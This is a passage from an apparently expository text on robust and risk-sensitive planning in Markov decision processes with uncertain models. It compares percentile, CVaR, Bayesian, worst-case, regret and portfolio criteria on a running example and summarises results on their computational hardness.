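$$\max_{\pi,\,z}\;z\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Pr\big(V_M(\pi)\ge z\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

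*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) obtains the distribution by updating a prior with recorded transitions. It also notes that the criterion is equivalent to maximising value at risk, a standard measure in finance.

If $p$ is uniform between 0.6 and 0.95, "variable" achieves at least 0.635 with probability 90% and at least 0.705 with probability 70%. A planner who wants 90% confidence therefore chooses "steady", while one who accepts 70% chooses "variable". The value can still fall below the chosen floor, and the criterion doesn't measure by how much. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) objects that the percentile approach is neither fully Bayesian nor provides a bound on performance. Conditional value at risk partly addresses this objection by averaging over the worst models. For the worst 10% of models, "variable"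 averages about 0.62.

A Bayesian planner, like that of Satia and Lave, maximises the average value, so it chooses "variable" under the uniform prior. This lowers the worst-case value to 0.6, and the planner gets no warning if its prior is wrong.

Both criteria are hard to compute for a model that is unknown but fixed. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate why with a machine that earns 1 per step until it stops. At each step it keeps going with probability $X$, which is fixed but unknown and uniform between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, the average value is

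$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1-X/2}\right]=2\ln2\approx1.386.$$

One step of a Bellman equation that uses the average $X$ of 1/2 turns the true value of 1.386 into $1+\tfrac14\cdot1.386\approx1.347$, so the true value does not solve the equation. The solution is 4/3, the value of a machine that draws a new $X$ at every step. The true value is higher because a machine still running after several steps probably has a high $X$. For the same reason, the average value of a policy differs from its value in the average model. Scheftelowitsch and colleagues use the latter.

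Benyamine and colleagues consider every criterion that depends only on the probability distribution of a policy's value and never falls when the value rises. They prove that if the model is fixed, only the worst case and the best case satisfy a Bellman equation in general, even when the uncertainty is independent between states. If a new model is drawn at every step, the average does too. The theorem excludes percentiles, conditional value at risk and any Hurwicz weight strictly between 0 and 1. This partly explains why the two extremes have dominated the field despite the complaints about them.

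One way to get around the theorem is to apply the caution again at each step. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a risk measure over the current beliefs about the model, and keeps both a Bellman equation and a deterministic optimal policy. The resulting score is harder to interpret, however. For example, a run might need two successes in a row, each with an unknown probability between 0 and 1. A Hurwicz weight of 1/2 gives this run a score of 1/2 when applied to the whole run, but 1/4 when applied step by step.

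Another approach is to search the policies directly. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, maximise a weighted average over a finite list of models. They start with a separate optimal policy for each model, then force these policies to agree on one decision after another, dropping any branch that cannot beat the best policy found so far. Their method finished 409 of 480 machine-maintenance problems with at most eight states within five minutes each, while a general-purpose solver finished 50. They also describe how to adapt the search to the worst-case, regret and percentile criteria.

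### Keeping several policies ready

All these rules commit the planner to one policy. If the model is fixed and the controller can observe how well it is doing, the planner can instead prepare a small set of policies and choose among them later. Engelen and colleagues call such a set a portfolio and judge it by

$$\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\Big(V^*(M)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V_M(\pi)\Big),$$

the regret of its best member in the least favourable model. They give the example of an actuator with an unknown slip $p$ between 0 and 1. The planner calibrates it to a multiple $c$ of 1/8, and it succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The best single calibration, $c=1/2$, has a regret of 1/4. Keeping 0, 1/2 and 1 available reduces this to 1/16, and five evenly spaced calibrations reduce it to 1/64.

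To build a portfolio of policies for a larger system, Engelen and colleagues divide the range of the unknown parameters into 100 cells and compute an optimal policy for the middle of each. They then group policies with similar regrets and keep one from each group. They tried this on drones in uncertain wind and on the cooling of a data centre.

| Policies in the portfolio | Regret, largest drone model | Regret, data centre |
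|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain comes from the second policy. In the data centre, however, a single policy was already within 1% of the largest possible value, 2,080. The figures are somewhat too low because they come from sampled parameter values, which may not include the worst one.

The regret of a portfolio is calculated as if the best member were already known, but finding it takes time. In the data-centre tests, the controller tried the members in turn, favouring those that might still prove best. With ten policies, it had identified the best one in only about half of the tests after 10,000 trial runs of 100 steps each. The policy it recommended by then was almost as good as the best, but few operators can run 10,000 trials. A controller with "steady" and "variable" in its portfolio also has a floor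 of only 0.6 while it tries "variable". The planner can avoid this by admitting only policies whose own floors are acceptable, but the portfolio will then be less varied.

Checking whether a given portfolio meets a regret limit is harder still. Engelen and colleagues show that it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers, even for sa-rectangular sets and systems without cycles.

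### The same example under every rule

The table applies each rule to the steady/variable example. The Bayesian and percentile rows assume a uniform prior.

| Rule | Choice | Floor | Largest regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | "steady" | 0.70 | 0.25 | Robust value iteration |
| Best-effort robust | "steady" | 0.70 | 0.25 | Often one further run |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | "variable" | 0.60 | 0.10 | No Bellman equation |
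| Minimax regret | "variable" in 71% of runs | 0.63 | 0.07 | NP-hard, even if sa-rectangular |
| Bayesian average | "variable" | 0.60 | 0.10 | NP-hard for a fixed model |
| Percentile, 90% | "steady" | 0.70 | 0.25 | NP-hard |
| Portfolio of both | Whichever proves better | 0.60 during trials | 0 once known | Hard even to certify |

The choice of rule matters more when the models differ more. Steimle and colleagues varied the differences between models in their maintenance problems, using up to 20 models. When the models were similar, the worst-case, percentile and average criteria gave nearly equal values, and averaging the parameters and solving one ordinary MDP often gave a result close to the optimum. When the models differed widely, the values diverged, and the planner's attitude to uncertainty mattered to the result.
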